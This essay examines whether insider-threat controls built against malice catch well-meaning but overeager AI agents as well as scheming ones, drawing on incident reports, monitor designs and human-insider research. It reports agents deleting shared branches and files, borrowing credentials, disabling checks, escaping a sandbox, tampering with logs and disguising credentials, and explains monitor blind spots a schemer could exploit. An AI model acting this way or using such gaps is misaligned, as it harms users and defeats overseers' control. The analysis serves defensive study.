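# Whether insider-threat controls built for malice catch well-meaning but overeager AI agents

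## Overeager agents, scheming agents and the controls borrowed from insider security

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands, edit files, send web requests or change cloud account settings, usually with the access rights of the person or organisation it works for. Organisations increasingly apply four controls to their own agents that security departments first designed to guard against disloyal employees: monitoring what an agent does, narrowing its access, looking for unusual behaviour, and requiring a person to approve risky steps.

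The problems these controls have to catch are often ordinary. Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel lines of work on the same code. Some exist only on the user's machine, and others are on a remote server that colleagues also use. The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a pattern to select some of them, and issued a command to delete those. The user may have meant only the local ones. Nobody had attacked the agent, and nothing suggests it had any aim beyond tidying the repository.

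### Four causes of a dangerous action

Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. The first is overeager behaviour, where the agent understands the goal and is trying to help, but takes initiative beyond what the user would approve, such as using a credential it happened to find or deleting something that seemed to be in the way. The second is an honest mistake, where the agent misjudges how far the effects of an action reach, for example by treating a shared resource as a test copy or somebody else's branch as its own. The third is prompt injection, where an outsider plants instructions in a file, web page or tool output and the agent follows those instead of its user's. The fourth is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see this fourth cause in practice, though it tests every model for it before release.

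The first two causes are harder to tell apart than the list suggests. In its log, Anthropic attributes a deletion of remote branches to "a misinterpreted instruction", which sounds like an honest mistake, yet the company counts it as overeagerness. The command is the same either way. The agent made a mistake if it thought the branches were its own, but it was overeager if it knew that colleagues used them and deleted them anyway because a thorough clean-up seemed to call for it.

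An overeager agent, then, pursues the goal its user set but takes actions the user did not authorise. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, turn this into a test that a program can apply. Let A be the set of actions that the user's request authorises, explicitly or implicitly, and let S be a list, fixed in advance, of sensitive places such as the folder that holds login keys. An action *op* is overeager when

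*op* ∉ A, and either *op* changes something in the environment or *op* reads from S.

In their leading example, a user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two files are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system, though its name, ".env.old", makes it look disposable. A cautious agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted all five. By the usual measure of success, it had completed the task because the rubbish was gone.

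The formula does not include the agent's intent. Qu and colleagues make the setting benign through their choice of tasks. Every request is harmless, and every task can be completed within the authorised scope. They treat capability failures and planted instructions as separate problems, but the formula alone would count an honest mistake the same way as deliberate overreach.

Most of the difficulty is in determining the set A, because users rarely list what is off limits. When Qu and colleagues removed an explicit statement of scope from otherwise identical requests, the share of Claude Code's runs with an overeager action rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. The agent respected stated boundaries but was worse at inferring unstated ones. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents stay within their permissions, lists vague scope as a source of pressure separate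 from planted instructions. It also lists tempting items just outside the task and long documents in which the agent loses track of an early detail that sets a boundary.

An agent can overreach without destroying anything. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) distinguishes action overreach, such as phoning an airport when the task did not call for it, from data overreach, such as reading a user's bank activity to help with a travel budget. Both can look helpful. Overreach can also happen outside programming. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (August 2026) reported that an Australian assistant, while booking gym classes for its user, removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. A survey of the security literature, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research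 for AI Coding Agents* (2026), places such conduct outside the field's two familiar categories because it is neither malicious nor a policy violation in the traditional sense.

A scheming agent pursues a goal of its own and deliberately hides this from the people overseeing it. A misaligned model that did not hide its goal would be dangerous, but it would not be scheming. Researchers differ on how strictly to define the term. The annotators' guide for *SchemeArena* (2026), a stress test for agents, requires deliberate hiding and a long-term goal of self-protection or gaining power. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) requires only covertness and some departure from what users or developers intended. Its collection of incidents from transcripts posted online therefore includes a coding agent that asked another company's model to transcribe a video and was refused.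 The agent reworded the request as an aid for people with hearing impairments, and the other model complied. The agent lied to complete the user's task rather than to pursue a goal of its own, so under the stricter definition it was overeager rather than scheming.

### Motive is an inference

Investigators have to infer an agent's goal from a record of its commands and messages, which sometimes includes the model's chain of thought (the written reasoning it produces before acting). They settle on the explanation that best fits the record, and "overeager" and "scheming" are names for two such explanations.

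Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that telling scheming from malfunction is perhaps the most fundamental difficulty in their data. An agent that deletes files without being asked may have an objective that conflicts with the user's, or it may have misunderstood the instruction or lost track of it. They told the model that scored their incidents to assume a mundane error when in doubt, and they concede that poor comprehension might better explain several of the worst losses they found, including deleted databases.

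An agent's chain of thought can help show whether it was scheming or overeager, but it is weak evidence on its own. A trace that reads like plotting may not reflect the process that produced the action, so Shaffer Shane and colleagues advise extra caution wherever the trace is the main evidence. An equal problem is that traces can omit what influenced the action. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on scheming with earlier attempts to find language in apes, cites experiments in which models relied on a hint but acknowledged it in only 20–30% of their reasoning traces.

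Concealment biases the record of overreach toward innocent explanations. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares scheming to a stock trader breaking the law to earn more and covering his tracks. If he is good at it, he looks from outside as lawful as an honest trader, and more effective. Reviewers who sensibly prefer the innocent explanation will therefore classify a competent schemer as overeager, or miss it entirely. Most recorded overreach is probably well-meant, but the record is poorly suited to finding the exceptions.

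Competent observers can also describe the same event differently. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. But Rob Schuett, an insider-threat investigator, wrote in SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* that the models were relentlessly pursuing the objective they had.

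### Insiders, human and artificial

Security departments have long dealt with this uncertainty about motive, because their definition of an insider does not depend on it. In *Defining Insider Threats*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) counts everyone with past or present authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them, as an insider. That includes a repair technician with a badge as well as a director. CISA defines an insider threat as the risk that an insider will use that access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm.

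CISA considers motive only when it sorts insiders into types. Malicious insiders mean to harm the organisation, for personal gain or over a grievance such as a missed promotion. Negligent insiders generally know the rules but ignore them, for example by letting a stranger follow them through a secure door or putting off a security update. Accidental insiders make mistakes, such as mistyping an address and sending a confidential document to a competitor. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency revised its broader guide for employers in September 2026 and that the guide still covers all three types.

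Some of Anthropic's four causes fit this scheme well. A scheming agent corresponds to the malicious insider, and an honest mistake to the accidental one. An agent controlled by planted instructions resembles a stolen account, which many practitioners treat as a separate category. The overeager agent is harder to place. It is not malicious, because it has no grudge and gains nothing, and it is not accidental, because it acts deliberately. Negligence is the closest match, since the agent disregards a boundary, but CISA's negligent insider is careless about the rules, while the overeager agent is, if anything, too conscientious about the task.

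The case for treating agents as insiders rests on access. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memorandum from the testing organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) define an insider as having authorised access and taking actions that can do damage, intentionally or not. They argue that AI models on classified government networks now have such access, and that models in tests have shown they can take such actions. Yet most existing insider programmes refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so agents fall outside them. The September 2026 revision of the US guide did not close this gap, since its new material on AI concerns the use of AI to deceive employees, according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026).

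The resemblance matters in practice because a valid credential looks the same whoever uses it. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes the danger to autonomy, since a misdirected agent can alter records or remove data over long periods under an identity that the system trusts. In a small demonstration, Schuett's team told an agent to find certain files on a company laptop and send them to a phone through a messaging service. The agent packed the files, split the archive to get under the service's size limit and sent everything. Because each step ran under the employee's credentials, every signal looked normal. Schuett works for DTEX, a company that sells insider-threat software, and the team had ordered the theft, but the agent overreached in how it carried it out. It fetched an unvetted compression program from a public repository, and in another run, when the messaging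 service failed, it uploaded the data to a public file-sharing site without being told to.

Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from agents "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by people. This is true of the damage agents can do and the credentials they hold, but less clearly true of the remedies, some of which work on people through their careers, their colleagues and their fear of dismissal. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber-security agencies from five countries wrote together, recommends the established controls for agents but warns that governance designed for humans does not always carry over to them.

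### What each control takes as its input

A monitor takes an agent's actions as its basic input and flags or blocks some of them. The monitor in Anthropic's auto mode, itself a language model, sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic strips out the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor into a bad decision. A fast first stage, instructed to lean towards blocking, decides whether to block each action, and a second stage reasons at length about whatever the first one blocked. In the branch case, the monitor would have to decide whether "clean up old branches" authorises this particular deletion. When the monitor blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent, which may try a safer route. Three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, bring in a human. Other monitors also read the agent's chain of thought. These come closest to taking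 motive as an input, but the chain of thought is a statement of reasons, with the weaknesses already described.

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. An administrator decides in advance which resources an agent may touch and which operations it may perform on them. The server refuses everything else, regardless of how the agent has behaved or why it made the request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend credentials that expire when the job ends and a fresh check at every request, because a permission checked once at start-up may be out of date by the time the agent uses it. Their example of a failure is a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the user who asked. If the branch-cleaning agent's credential had not allowed it to delete on the remote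 server, its command would have failed.

Anomaly detection flags behaviour that departs from what is normal, as defined by a fixed rule (such as a limit on deletions per hour) or a baseline that software learns from past activity. Because it measures how unusual an action is, not how dangerous, it can flag a harmless new task and miss a harmful act that resembles the agent's daily work. The method already struggles with human insiders, since everyone under observation is an authorised user doing a job. Mika Aalto, who runs the security-training company Hoxhunt, told SecureWorld that the search is for "needles in boxes of needles". For agents, the joint guidance adds looking for discrepancies between what an agent said it would do and what it then did, a comparison that is hard to make with employees.

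Human approval makes the agent wait for a person's agreement before it takes chosen kinds of action. The approver judges the proposed action as the screen presents it, using whatever else they know. That knowledge gives this control an advantage over the other three, because the user who typed "clean up old branches" knows which branches they meant. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want approval for steps where an error would be serious, such as deleting critical records, and they want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which steps those are. The control weakens when approvers stop paying attention. Claude Code by default asks before it runs commands or changes files, and Anthropic found that users accept 93% of the requests and that many no longer look closely.

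None of these controls takes motive itself as an input. Anthropic does not regard this as a defect in its monitor, because the defence is to block a dangerous action whichever of the four causes produced it.

### Two ways to be wrong

Any control that flags or blocks actions can make two kinds of error. Its false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it flags or blocks. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a week, 20 of them dangerous, and a monitor blocks 15 of the dangerous actions and 49 of the harmless ones. The monitor has missed 5 of 20 dangerous actions, a false-negative rate of 25%, and blocked 49 of 980 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 5%. Because dangerous actions are rare, about three-quarters of the 64 blocked actions are false alarms, even with a 5% false-positive rate. A stricter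 monitor would miss fewer dangerous actions but block more harmless ones.

A single false-negative rate can also hide the most important comparison here, between how often the monitor misses overeager actions and how often it misses scheming ones. If 16 of the 20 dangerous actions were overeager and 4 were scheming, and all 5 misses were overeager actions, the monitor missed 31% of the overeager actions and none of the scheming ones, though its overall rate was 25%. Anthropic's published figure for its own monitor, a 17% false-negative rate on real overeager actions, is useful partly because it doesn't mix the two kinds.

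A comparable figure for scheming is harder to get because nobody can count the actions that an agent has successfully hidden. Researchers have to stage the behaviour and measure a visible proxy. OpenAI and Apollo Research used "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to the task. They also found that models schemed less when they mentioned in their reasoning that they might be under evaluation, so staged cases may differ from real ones in the very behaviour that a control would need to detect.

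## Three answers to the question and where they part

People who build, sell or study controls for AI agents disagree about whether an agent's good intentions make it harder to stop. Some hold that motive makes no difference, because a control acts on what an agent can reach and what it does. Others hold that controls designed against malice rely on signs a helpful agent never gives. Still others think a helpful agent is easier to catch because it does not hide, and worry that developers who can stop one will assume they are also safe from an agent that schemes. Versions of all three views have appeared under Anthropic's name, two of them in the same engineering post, so they may conflict less than they seem to.

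### Motive makes no difference

After listing its four causes of dangerous actions, Anthropic wrote that "in all four cases, the defense is to block the action." One of its examples shows why a developer might believe this. An agent reads a file in which an attacker has planted an instruction to send the user's login keys to an outside address "for validation", and the agent prepares the web request. The monitor never sees the file, but it can still block the request because sending keys to a stranger goes against what the user asked for, whether the agent was tricked, was trying to help or was pursuing its own goals. The monitor's default rules, of which there are more than twenty, also describe acts, such as destroying data beyond recovery, disabling logs or pushing changes past review, without mentioning the reasons for them.

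The case is stronger still for least privilege, since a server that refuses deletions from a credential refuses them from everyone who uses that credential. In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI wrote that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication "remain as vital as ever". It attributes the intrusion to models trying to solve the tests it had set them, so the advice comes from an incident without a conventional attacker. OpenAI also warns against assuming that any single control is fully robust and wants several independent controls for each objective. Its own isolation had just failed, and it is stating what it thinks good controls would do, not reporting measurements of what they did.

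Google DeepMind has gone furthest in adopting the insider model. Shah and Flynn (2026), in *Securing the future of AI agents*, describe a plan that treats any untrusted agent as a possible "insider threat", like a disloyal employee with a valid building pass. The plan breaks possible attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of human attackers' techniques. Shah and Flynn compare the result to a driving instructor's dual controls, since the instructor trusts the student but can still reach the brake. Planning for the worst is appealing because a system that can contain an agent trying to defeat it should also contain one that isn't.

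DeepMind also has some evidence from a prototype monitor, which reviewed a million coding tasks and sorted the events it flagged by the types of threat in the plan. Most of these events did not come from adversarial intent. Shah and Flynn say they often came from misinterpretation or from overeagerness to achieve the user's goal. So a monitor organised around attackers' techniques does catch some well-meaning overreach. But the count covers only flagged events, so it doesn't show how much overreach the monitor misses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents commit 990 overeager acts and 10 scheming ones, and that a monitor catches every scheming act but only 30% of the overeager ones. It will flag 297 overeager acts and 10 scheming ones. About 97% of its correct flags will concern well-meaning agents, even though it misses 70% of the overeager acts.

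Security practitioners make a similar case from experience. An SC Media commentary recommends "the same disciplines that work against human insider risk, rebuilt for machine speed". It advises companies to keep a roster of their agents, as they do of their staff, and to record what each agent normally reads and calls so that they can tell when it departs from its past behavior. The commentary likens written rules and system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) to an employee handbook, necessary but easy to get around.

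The argument from the worst case has a gap, however, because developers test controls only against the attacks they have thought of, and those tend to look malicious. A control would have to stop every move open to a determined adversary to guarantee that it also stopped the helpful agent, since one of those moves is to behave exactly like a helpful agent.

### Controls built for malice miss the helpful agent

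In *AI agents are an insider-risk problem, not a perimeter-security one* (2026), WorkOS, a company that sells sign-in and access software, makes a fuller case for treating the well-meaning agent as a separate problem. It accepts most of the comparison with insiders, because an agent that goes wrong did not break in; somebody gave it access and a task. But WorkOS objects to looking for a motive. Programmes for human staff watch for money trouble, resentment, changes in habits and suspicious access around the time of a resignation. An agent, WorkOS writes, has "no grudge, no debt, no resignation date". It has an objective, and often only a vague idea of that objective's limits.

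WorkOS illustrates this with an agent that Anthropic used to help with technical incidents. The agent could read logs from live systems, run a discussion channel and draft a report, but it could not change those systems. During one incident, it found the cause before an engineer arrived. It reasoned that it had done what it was asked and that the human was not there, and it considered whether to fix the problem. It then requested a repair from another internal system that could write code. WorkOS says that a detector built for disgruntled employees would have flagged nothing.

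That is probably true of the detector but less true of the other borrowed controls. Despite its narrow access, the agent got the repair written through another system, but a person reviewed the code before it reached production. The remedies WorkOS recommends are borrowed too. It wants tasks scoped so tightly that "helpful" and "authorized" describe the same actions, checkpoints before anything irreversible, and identities that expire when a task ends. These are least privilege and human approval, which WorkOS compares to managing "a very earnest intern". It objects to detection that depends on guessing intent, and it has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells access software.

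The absence of warning signs such as debts or a resignation date also cannot explain why an overeager agent would be harder to catch than a scheming one, because a scheming agent lacks them too. Anthropic, which calls overeager behaviour "tricky to catch", offers a better explanation. A schemer's reasoning may contain a plan to deceive somebody, and its actions may serve no purpose in the task, whereas an overeager agent plans how to finish the job, and its actions look like sensible problem-solving taken further than the user intended. In Anthropic's log, an agent that hit a login error began searching configuration files for other keys. Another agent, told "cancel my job", picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A third saw a deployment fail a preliminary check and ran it again with the check switched off. A competent engineer might do any of these things with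 permission.

*AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes the same problem in terms of access. It warns about an action that "technically fits its permissions but violates intent". In its example, an agent that resolves IT tickets and has access to a cloud console tries to help by fixing a fault, but raises its own privileges or changes settings without authorisation to do so. In the alliance's survey, only 8% of organisations said their agents never exceed their intended permissions, and 53% said they do so occasionally or sometimes. Respondents could report only the overreach they had noticed, so the survey shows that the problem is common but not how much of it goes unnoticed.

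ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, attributes the weakness to how security programmes are designed. According to an article it published on unwitting insiders, these programmes assume people who work fairly predictable hours in known roles and can explain what they did. An AI system can cause a catastrophe without a motive, either because it has excessive permissions and poor oversight or because it has an overriding drive to complete its task.

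The same bias affects how developers test their controls. As Qu and colleagues point out, most safety tests for agents rely on hostile inputs such as malicious instructions, risky tools or planted text, and these tests cannot detect a failure that begins with a harmless request. Capability tests also miss such failures because they check only whether the agent completed the task. A developer could therefore tune a control until it passed all these tests and still not know whether it would stop an overeager agent.

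### The overeager agent is the easy case

Much of the theory behind the remaining view comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs*, where he asks why schemers deserve more worry than other misaligned models. He is writing about models in training rather than agents at work, but the reasoning carries over. Some misaligned models want only a high score on the current episode, the stretch of work that training grades as a unit. A tester can discover this with what Carlsmith calls an "honest test", which makes revealing its goal the model's best option. For example, the tester might let the model control how its score is assigned and watch what it does. Other models have goals that end with the episode but don't involve the score, such as satisfying their curiosity. These are even easier to test, because they will pursue the goal openly and accept a bad score.

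A schemer may pass the same test. It gains more by appearing loyal until a better opportunity comes, so it can turn down whatever the tester offers. It may also perform badly on purpose to hide an ability, or plant a weakness in a company's code for later use. Carlsmith adds that a schemer might fear discovery so much that it attempts nothing until it is extremely confident of success. In that case a control would have nothing to catch, so its clean record would be useless as evidence.

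An overeager agent is closer to Carlsmith's short-sighted models than to his schemers. It tries to finish its current task right away, and anyone can provoke it by offering a tempting shortcut. Some recorded cases were very public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that the company had told to post the results of an experiment only on Slack, the workplace messaging service. The experiment's instructions, however, called for a public submission on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a hole in its sealed test environment, found one and posted the submission publicly.

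In response to this case, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that models are largely escaping to report that they have finished their tasks, which is "seemingly" great news. He included the qualifier because models might also escape for other reasons, and nobody would find out about those escapes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, raises a similar concern in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, its catalogue of 44 incidents. It concludes that routine monitoring could catch every one of them if companies applied it, but says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to report or catch.

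The worry extends to the figures that developers publish. OpenAI has reported that the monitor it uses on its own agents flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, objects that this "tells us little if employees only catch obvious cases". Both OpenAI and Anthropic also test their monitors on synthetic attacks, transcripts written to show harmful actions a misaligned model might take. GovAI accepts the method but says the results are informative only if the invented attacks resemble real ones, and for scheming, developers have few real attacks to compare them with.

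Anthropic reasons similarly in its risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. It reported that the model was willing to take misaligned actions "in service of completing difficult tasks", but it did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals. It concluded that the willingness to overreach did not imply a significantly higher risk of significantly harmful actions. That conclusion is about severe harm, so a business that has lost its customer records to an overeager agent could accept it and still want better controls.

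### How all three can be right

A short formula shows how the three views fit together. Suppose that a control sees only certain features of an agent's behaviour, such as the command, its target and the user's earlier messages. Let *x* stand for one combination of these features. The chance that the control catches a dangerous act, given the agent's motive, is then

P(caught | motive) = Σₓ P(caught | *x*) × P(*x* | motive)

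P(caught | *x*) is the share of dangerous acts with features *x* that the control catches. P(*x* | motive) is the share of dangerous acts by agents with that motive that have features *x*. Multiplying the two for each combination of features and adding up the results gives the overall catch rate for that motive.

The formula assumes that the control is blind to motive, meaning that among acts with the same features *x*, it catches the same share whatever the motive. This assumption still holds if a monitor also reads the agent's chain of thought, because the text of that reasoning counts as part of *x*. Motive affects the catch rate only through the second factor, because agents that want different things tend to behave differently, and this difference is enough to make a blind control catch unequal shares across motives.

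Two examples with invented numbers show that the inequality can go either way. Imagine first a monitor that is weak on disguised acts. It catches 95% of dangerous acts done openly and 50% of those that the agent has disguised. Overeager agents disguise 10% of their dangerous acts, and scheming agents disguise 80%. The monitor then catches

- overeager acts: 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.905, or about 90%
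- scheming acts: 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.59, or 59%

Now imagine a monitor that copes with disguise but is weak on acts that resemble something the user agreed to, as a mass deletion resembles "clean up old branches". It catches 60% of these consent-like acts and 94% of all others. Overeager agents start from the user's request and stretch it, so 70% of their dangerous acts are consent-like. Schemers pursue aims that have little to do with the request, and only 10% of theirs are. The order reverses:

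- overeager acts: 0.30 × 0.94 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.702, or about 70%
- scheming acts: 0.90 × 0.94 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.906, or about 91%

When there are only two kinds of act, as here, the gap in catch rate between the motives equals how much worse the monitor does on the difficult kind multiplied by how much more often one type of agent commits it. The gap is 0.45 × 0.70, or about 32 percentage points, in the disguise example and 0.34 × 0.60, or about 20, in the consent example. If either difference is zero, there is no gap. The claim that motive makes no difference is therefore exactly right for a server that refuses every deletion under a read-only credential, since its catch rate does not vary with how the deletion looks, but wrong for a monitor that is weakest on the acts through which helpful agents do most of their damage.

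The disguise example also shows why a monitor's success with overeager agents is such weak evidence of how well it would catch schemers. Suppose the monitor caught none of the disguised acts instead of half. Its score on overeager agents would fall only from about 90% to about 86%, because those agents disguise so little, while its score on schemers would fall from 59% to 19%. A small test of overeager agents could easily miss this weakness. Anthropic's collection of real overeager actions contains 52 cases, and on a set of that size, a monitor that caught half of the disguised acts would catch fewer than three more cases than one that caught none.

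The formula makes every control look better than it is because it treats the mix of behaviour as fixed. A schemer that learned of the weakness in the consent example could wait for loosely worded requests and hide its actions inside them. If all its dangerous acts were consent-like, the monitor would catch 60% of them, a smaller share than it catches from overeager agents. Overeager agents can also change their behaviour, without any wish to deceive, by trying again after each refusal until something works. OpenAI warns that a model working over long periods can learn the blind spots of an approval system in this way.

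The number of acts matters as well as the miss rate. If the monitor in the disguise example faced 1,000 overeager acts and 10 scheming ones, it would miss about 95 overeager acts and 4 scheming ones. A security manager running a system now will reasonably worry about the 95, but Carlsmith worries that the 4 could include the act that matters most.

### The facts that divide the views

The answer depends largely on whether monitors can judge consent. Anthropic tells its monitor to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Under this rule, a user who asks "can we fix this?" has not ordered a fix. If monitors can apply this rule reliably, they will stop mistaking acts that resemble consent for permission, and an agent's helpfulness will no longer accidentally hide its unauthorised actions. However, in most of the misses Anthropic examined, the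 monitor had recognised the danger and then accepted something short of permission.

Monitors would have less to judge if organisations could limit access to what the task requires. John "Four" Flynn, who runs security and privacy at Google DeepMind, thinks permissions based on job roles cannot do this, because one agent may do the work of several roles within minutes. According to Security Boulevard's *Google DeepMind Treats Advanced AI as ‘Insider Threats’ in New Cybersecurity Roadmap* (2026), the company is building systems that grant and revoke access task by task. When access closely fits the task, the agent's motive does not matter. But some tasks require a dangerous permission. An agent that must delete some remote branches needs permission to delete, and unless that permission names the branches, someone still has to judge which ones to delete.

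It is also unclear whether overreach looks unusual. The advice in SC Media to compare each agent with its own history assumes that it does. The Cloud Security Alliance survey suggests a problem with this, since software that learns from the history of an agent that regularly exceeds its permissions will treat overreach as normal. An agent that wipes a live database for the first time should still stand out, but one that borrows the same spare credential every week may not. In a long task, each step can also look acceptable while the whole sequence produces a result the user would never have approved.

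Flags and approval requests achieve nothing unless people respond to them. In the alliance's survey, 58% of organisations said they take five hours or more to detect and respond to an incident involving an agent, which is long enough for an agent to delete a great deal. People may also see a problem and decide not to stop the work. In June 2026, about two weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, an alert led OpenAI staff to agents that were misusing an internal software store during a test, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop. If people relax when an agent seems to be merely working hard at its assignment, its good intentions can weaken even a control that doesn't depend on motive.

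Overeager agents are the easy case only if they stay open about what they do, and the evidence on this is mixed. METR found both overreach and some deception in 25 of its 44 incidents. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that agents in the Hugging Face case tried to tamper with logs so that an automatic scorer would accept their cheating. An agent can also be open with one observer and evasive with another. One of OpenAI's models disguised a credential to get it past a scanner while telling the user that it was doing so. If overeager agents disguised 60% of their dangerous acts instead of 10%, the monitor in the disguise example would catch 68% of those acts rather than 90%. The agents would no longer be easy to catch, and a control's record against them would be better evidence of how well it would work against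 a schemer.

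## What research on human insiders found about people who meant no harm

Security researchers were studying well-meaning insiders long before organisations gave AI agents accounts, and their work can help test the claim that controls built for malice miss well-meaning agents. If the claim is right, organisations that watch for spies and thieves should also overlook employees who break rules to finish a job. The research mostly supports this for controls that look for signs of motive. Controls that act on data or access do better, since they stop or record some well-meant rule-breaking regardless of motive. But strict controls also cause some of the rule-breaking they are meant to prevent.

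### The unintentional insider

The CERT insider-threat team at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute keeps a database of insider cases. In May 2013 it published a foundational study of insiders who do harm without meaning to. The study defined them by four conditions. The person is a current or former employee, contractor or business partner. They have or had authorised access to the organisation's network, systems or data. They act, or fail to act, without malicious intent. Their action or inaction causes harm, or substantially raises the chance of serious harm later.

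Greitzer, Strozer and colleagues presented the results at a 2014 conference, in *Unintentional Insider Threat*, and added that the insider causes the harm "unwittingly". They say a person who knowingly breaks a rule can still be an unintentional insider, because malice means intending harm. Their example is a guard who doesn't check every badge and lets in somebody who sets the building on fire. If the definition covered software, most overeager agents would meet it.

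The cases CERT collected resemble overeager agents less than the definition does. The team found 35 incidents with enough detail to analyse, drawn from public sources and its own database. In 49% of them, somebody disclosed information by accident, for example by posting it on a public website or emailing it to the wrong person. Lost or stolen laptops, drives and other devices accounted for 28%, and paper records for 6%. In the remaining 17%, an outsider deceived an employee, often with a fake email, to get malicious software in. In the terms used for agents, the first three groups are honest mistakes and the last is planted instructions. CERT had no separate category for employees who break a rule to get a task done. Such employees may also be rare in a collection like this because what they do, such as borrowing a password, usually attracts less attention than a confidential file on a public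 website.

Greitzer and colleagues drew their list of causes from a review of earlier research, not from the 35 cases. Many are working conditions, such as job pressure, poor procedures, sudden changes of routine and security tools that ordinary users find confusing. People under a heavy mental workload tend to lower their standards and skip security steps, even critical ones. Among personality traits, agreeableness, which goes with trust, altruism and compliance, may be the most closely associated with falling for an outsider's manipulation. Developers train agents to be helpful and compliant, so the disposition that leads an agent to overreach could also make it easier to hijack, though this is only an inference from research on people.

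Greitzer and colleagues first proposed reducing time pressure and workload, training staff, and making security tools easier to use. They then proposed safeguards for the mistakes that still happen, such as software that recognises sensitive data leaving the organisation, or a way to wipe a lost laptop remotely. None of these remedies involves looking for ill intent. They had not tested any of the proposals and described them as speculation that needed further research, but they did conclude that training has limits and that organisations need automatic safeguards against the remaining errors.

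### Breaking rules to get the job done

Research on deliberate but non-malicious violations comes closer to overeagerness. *Understanding Nonmalicious Security Violations in the Workplace* (Guo et al., 2011) defines such a violation as intentional and voluntary rule-breaking that benefits the employee, carries no malicious intent, and may cause damage or a security risk. In its survey of people who use computers at work, respondents were more inclined to break a rule when doing so would help them do their job, when the risk seemed small, when their workgroup accepted it, and when it fit how they saw themselves. Neither their attitude to the security policy nor the punishment they expected had a significant effect. The survey measured intentions, so it doesn't show how often people actually broke rules.

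*Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analysed employees' own accounts of what they do, drawn from 118 interviews of about 50 minutes each with staff of a large multinational company in Britain and the United States. The company's security chief encouraged people to take part and promised that nobody would identify them or follow up. The interviewers asked what people knew about a set of company policies and how they had found working with them, but did not ask them to admit to breaking them.

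All 118 employees understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. But 53 said security mechanisms had blocked their main task, and 43 described getting around them in ways the company had not approved. One had learned from colleagues to ask outside senders to change a file's extension so it would get through the company's filter. Thirteen spoke of people using a colleague's account because their own access took too long to arrive. One new team member waited about four months for access and was about to leave by the time he got it. Another employee moved files on an unencrypted memory stick, knowing that policy required an encrypted one, and deleted the copy afterwards.

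Kirlappos and colleagues call such practices "shadow security", because staff replace an official rule they find unworkable with a precaution of their own. The precaution may be weaker than they think, as with the deleted file on the memory stick. The counts are rough because they show only how many people mentioned a practice in conversation, which could understate how common it was. The participants all worked for one company, and those who answered its newsletter's call to talk about security may have cared about it more than their colleagues did.

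The study supports the view that well-meaning insiders are easy to miss. Their workarounds were usually invisible to the security department and senior management, while line managers often tolerated them because they too put getting work done ahead of security. Kirlappos and colleagues warn companies not to take an absence of complaints as proof that a control works. Citing earlier research, they add that widespread rule-breaking makes the signs of a real attack hard to see. If that carries over to agents, a company that lets its overeager agents borrow credentials every day will also find it harder to detect a scheming one.

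The study is less clear about prevention. A filter that checked file extensions failed as soon as people learned to change them. Kirlappos and colleagues accept that rigid technical controls may stop workarounds from developing, but expect such controls to make staff resentful and more alienated from the security department. They would rather find and change the rules that obstruct work. An organisation could do the same with agents by treating repeated attempts to get past a control as a sign that an agent's permissions do not match its task. It would still have to decide whether to widen the permissions or withdraw the task.

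### Which warning signs a well-meaning person shows

The usual warning signs of a malicious insider are grievances, which give a reason for sabotage; money trouble, which gives a reason to sell secrets; a resignation, which leaves little time to take anything; and unusual copying of data, which may be the theft itself. Looking for these signs draws on research into people who meant to do damage. For instance, the Software Engineering Institute (2006) examined the psychology of spies and saboteurs and built a model of each.

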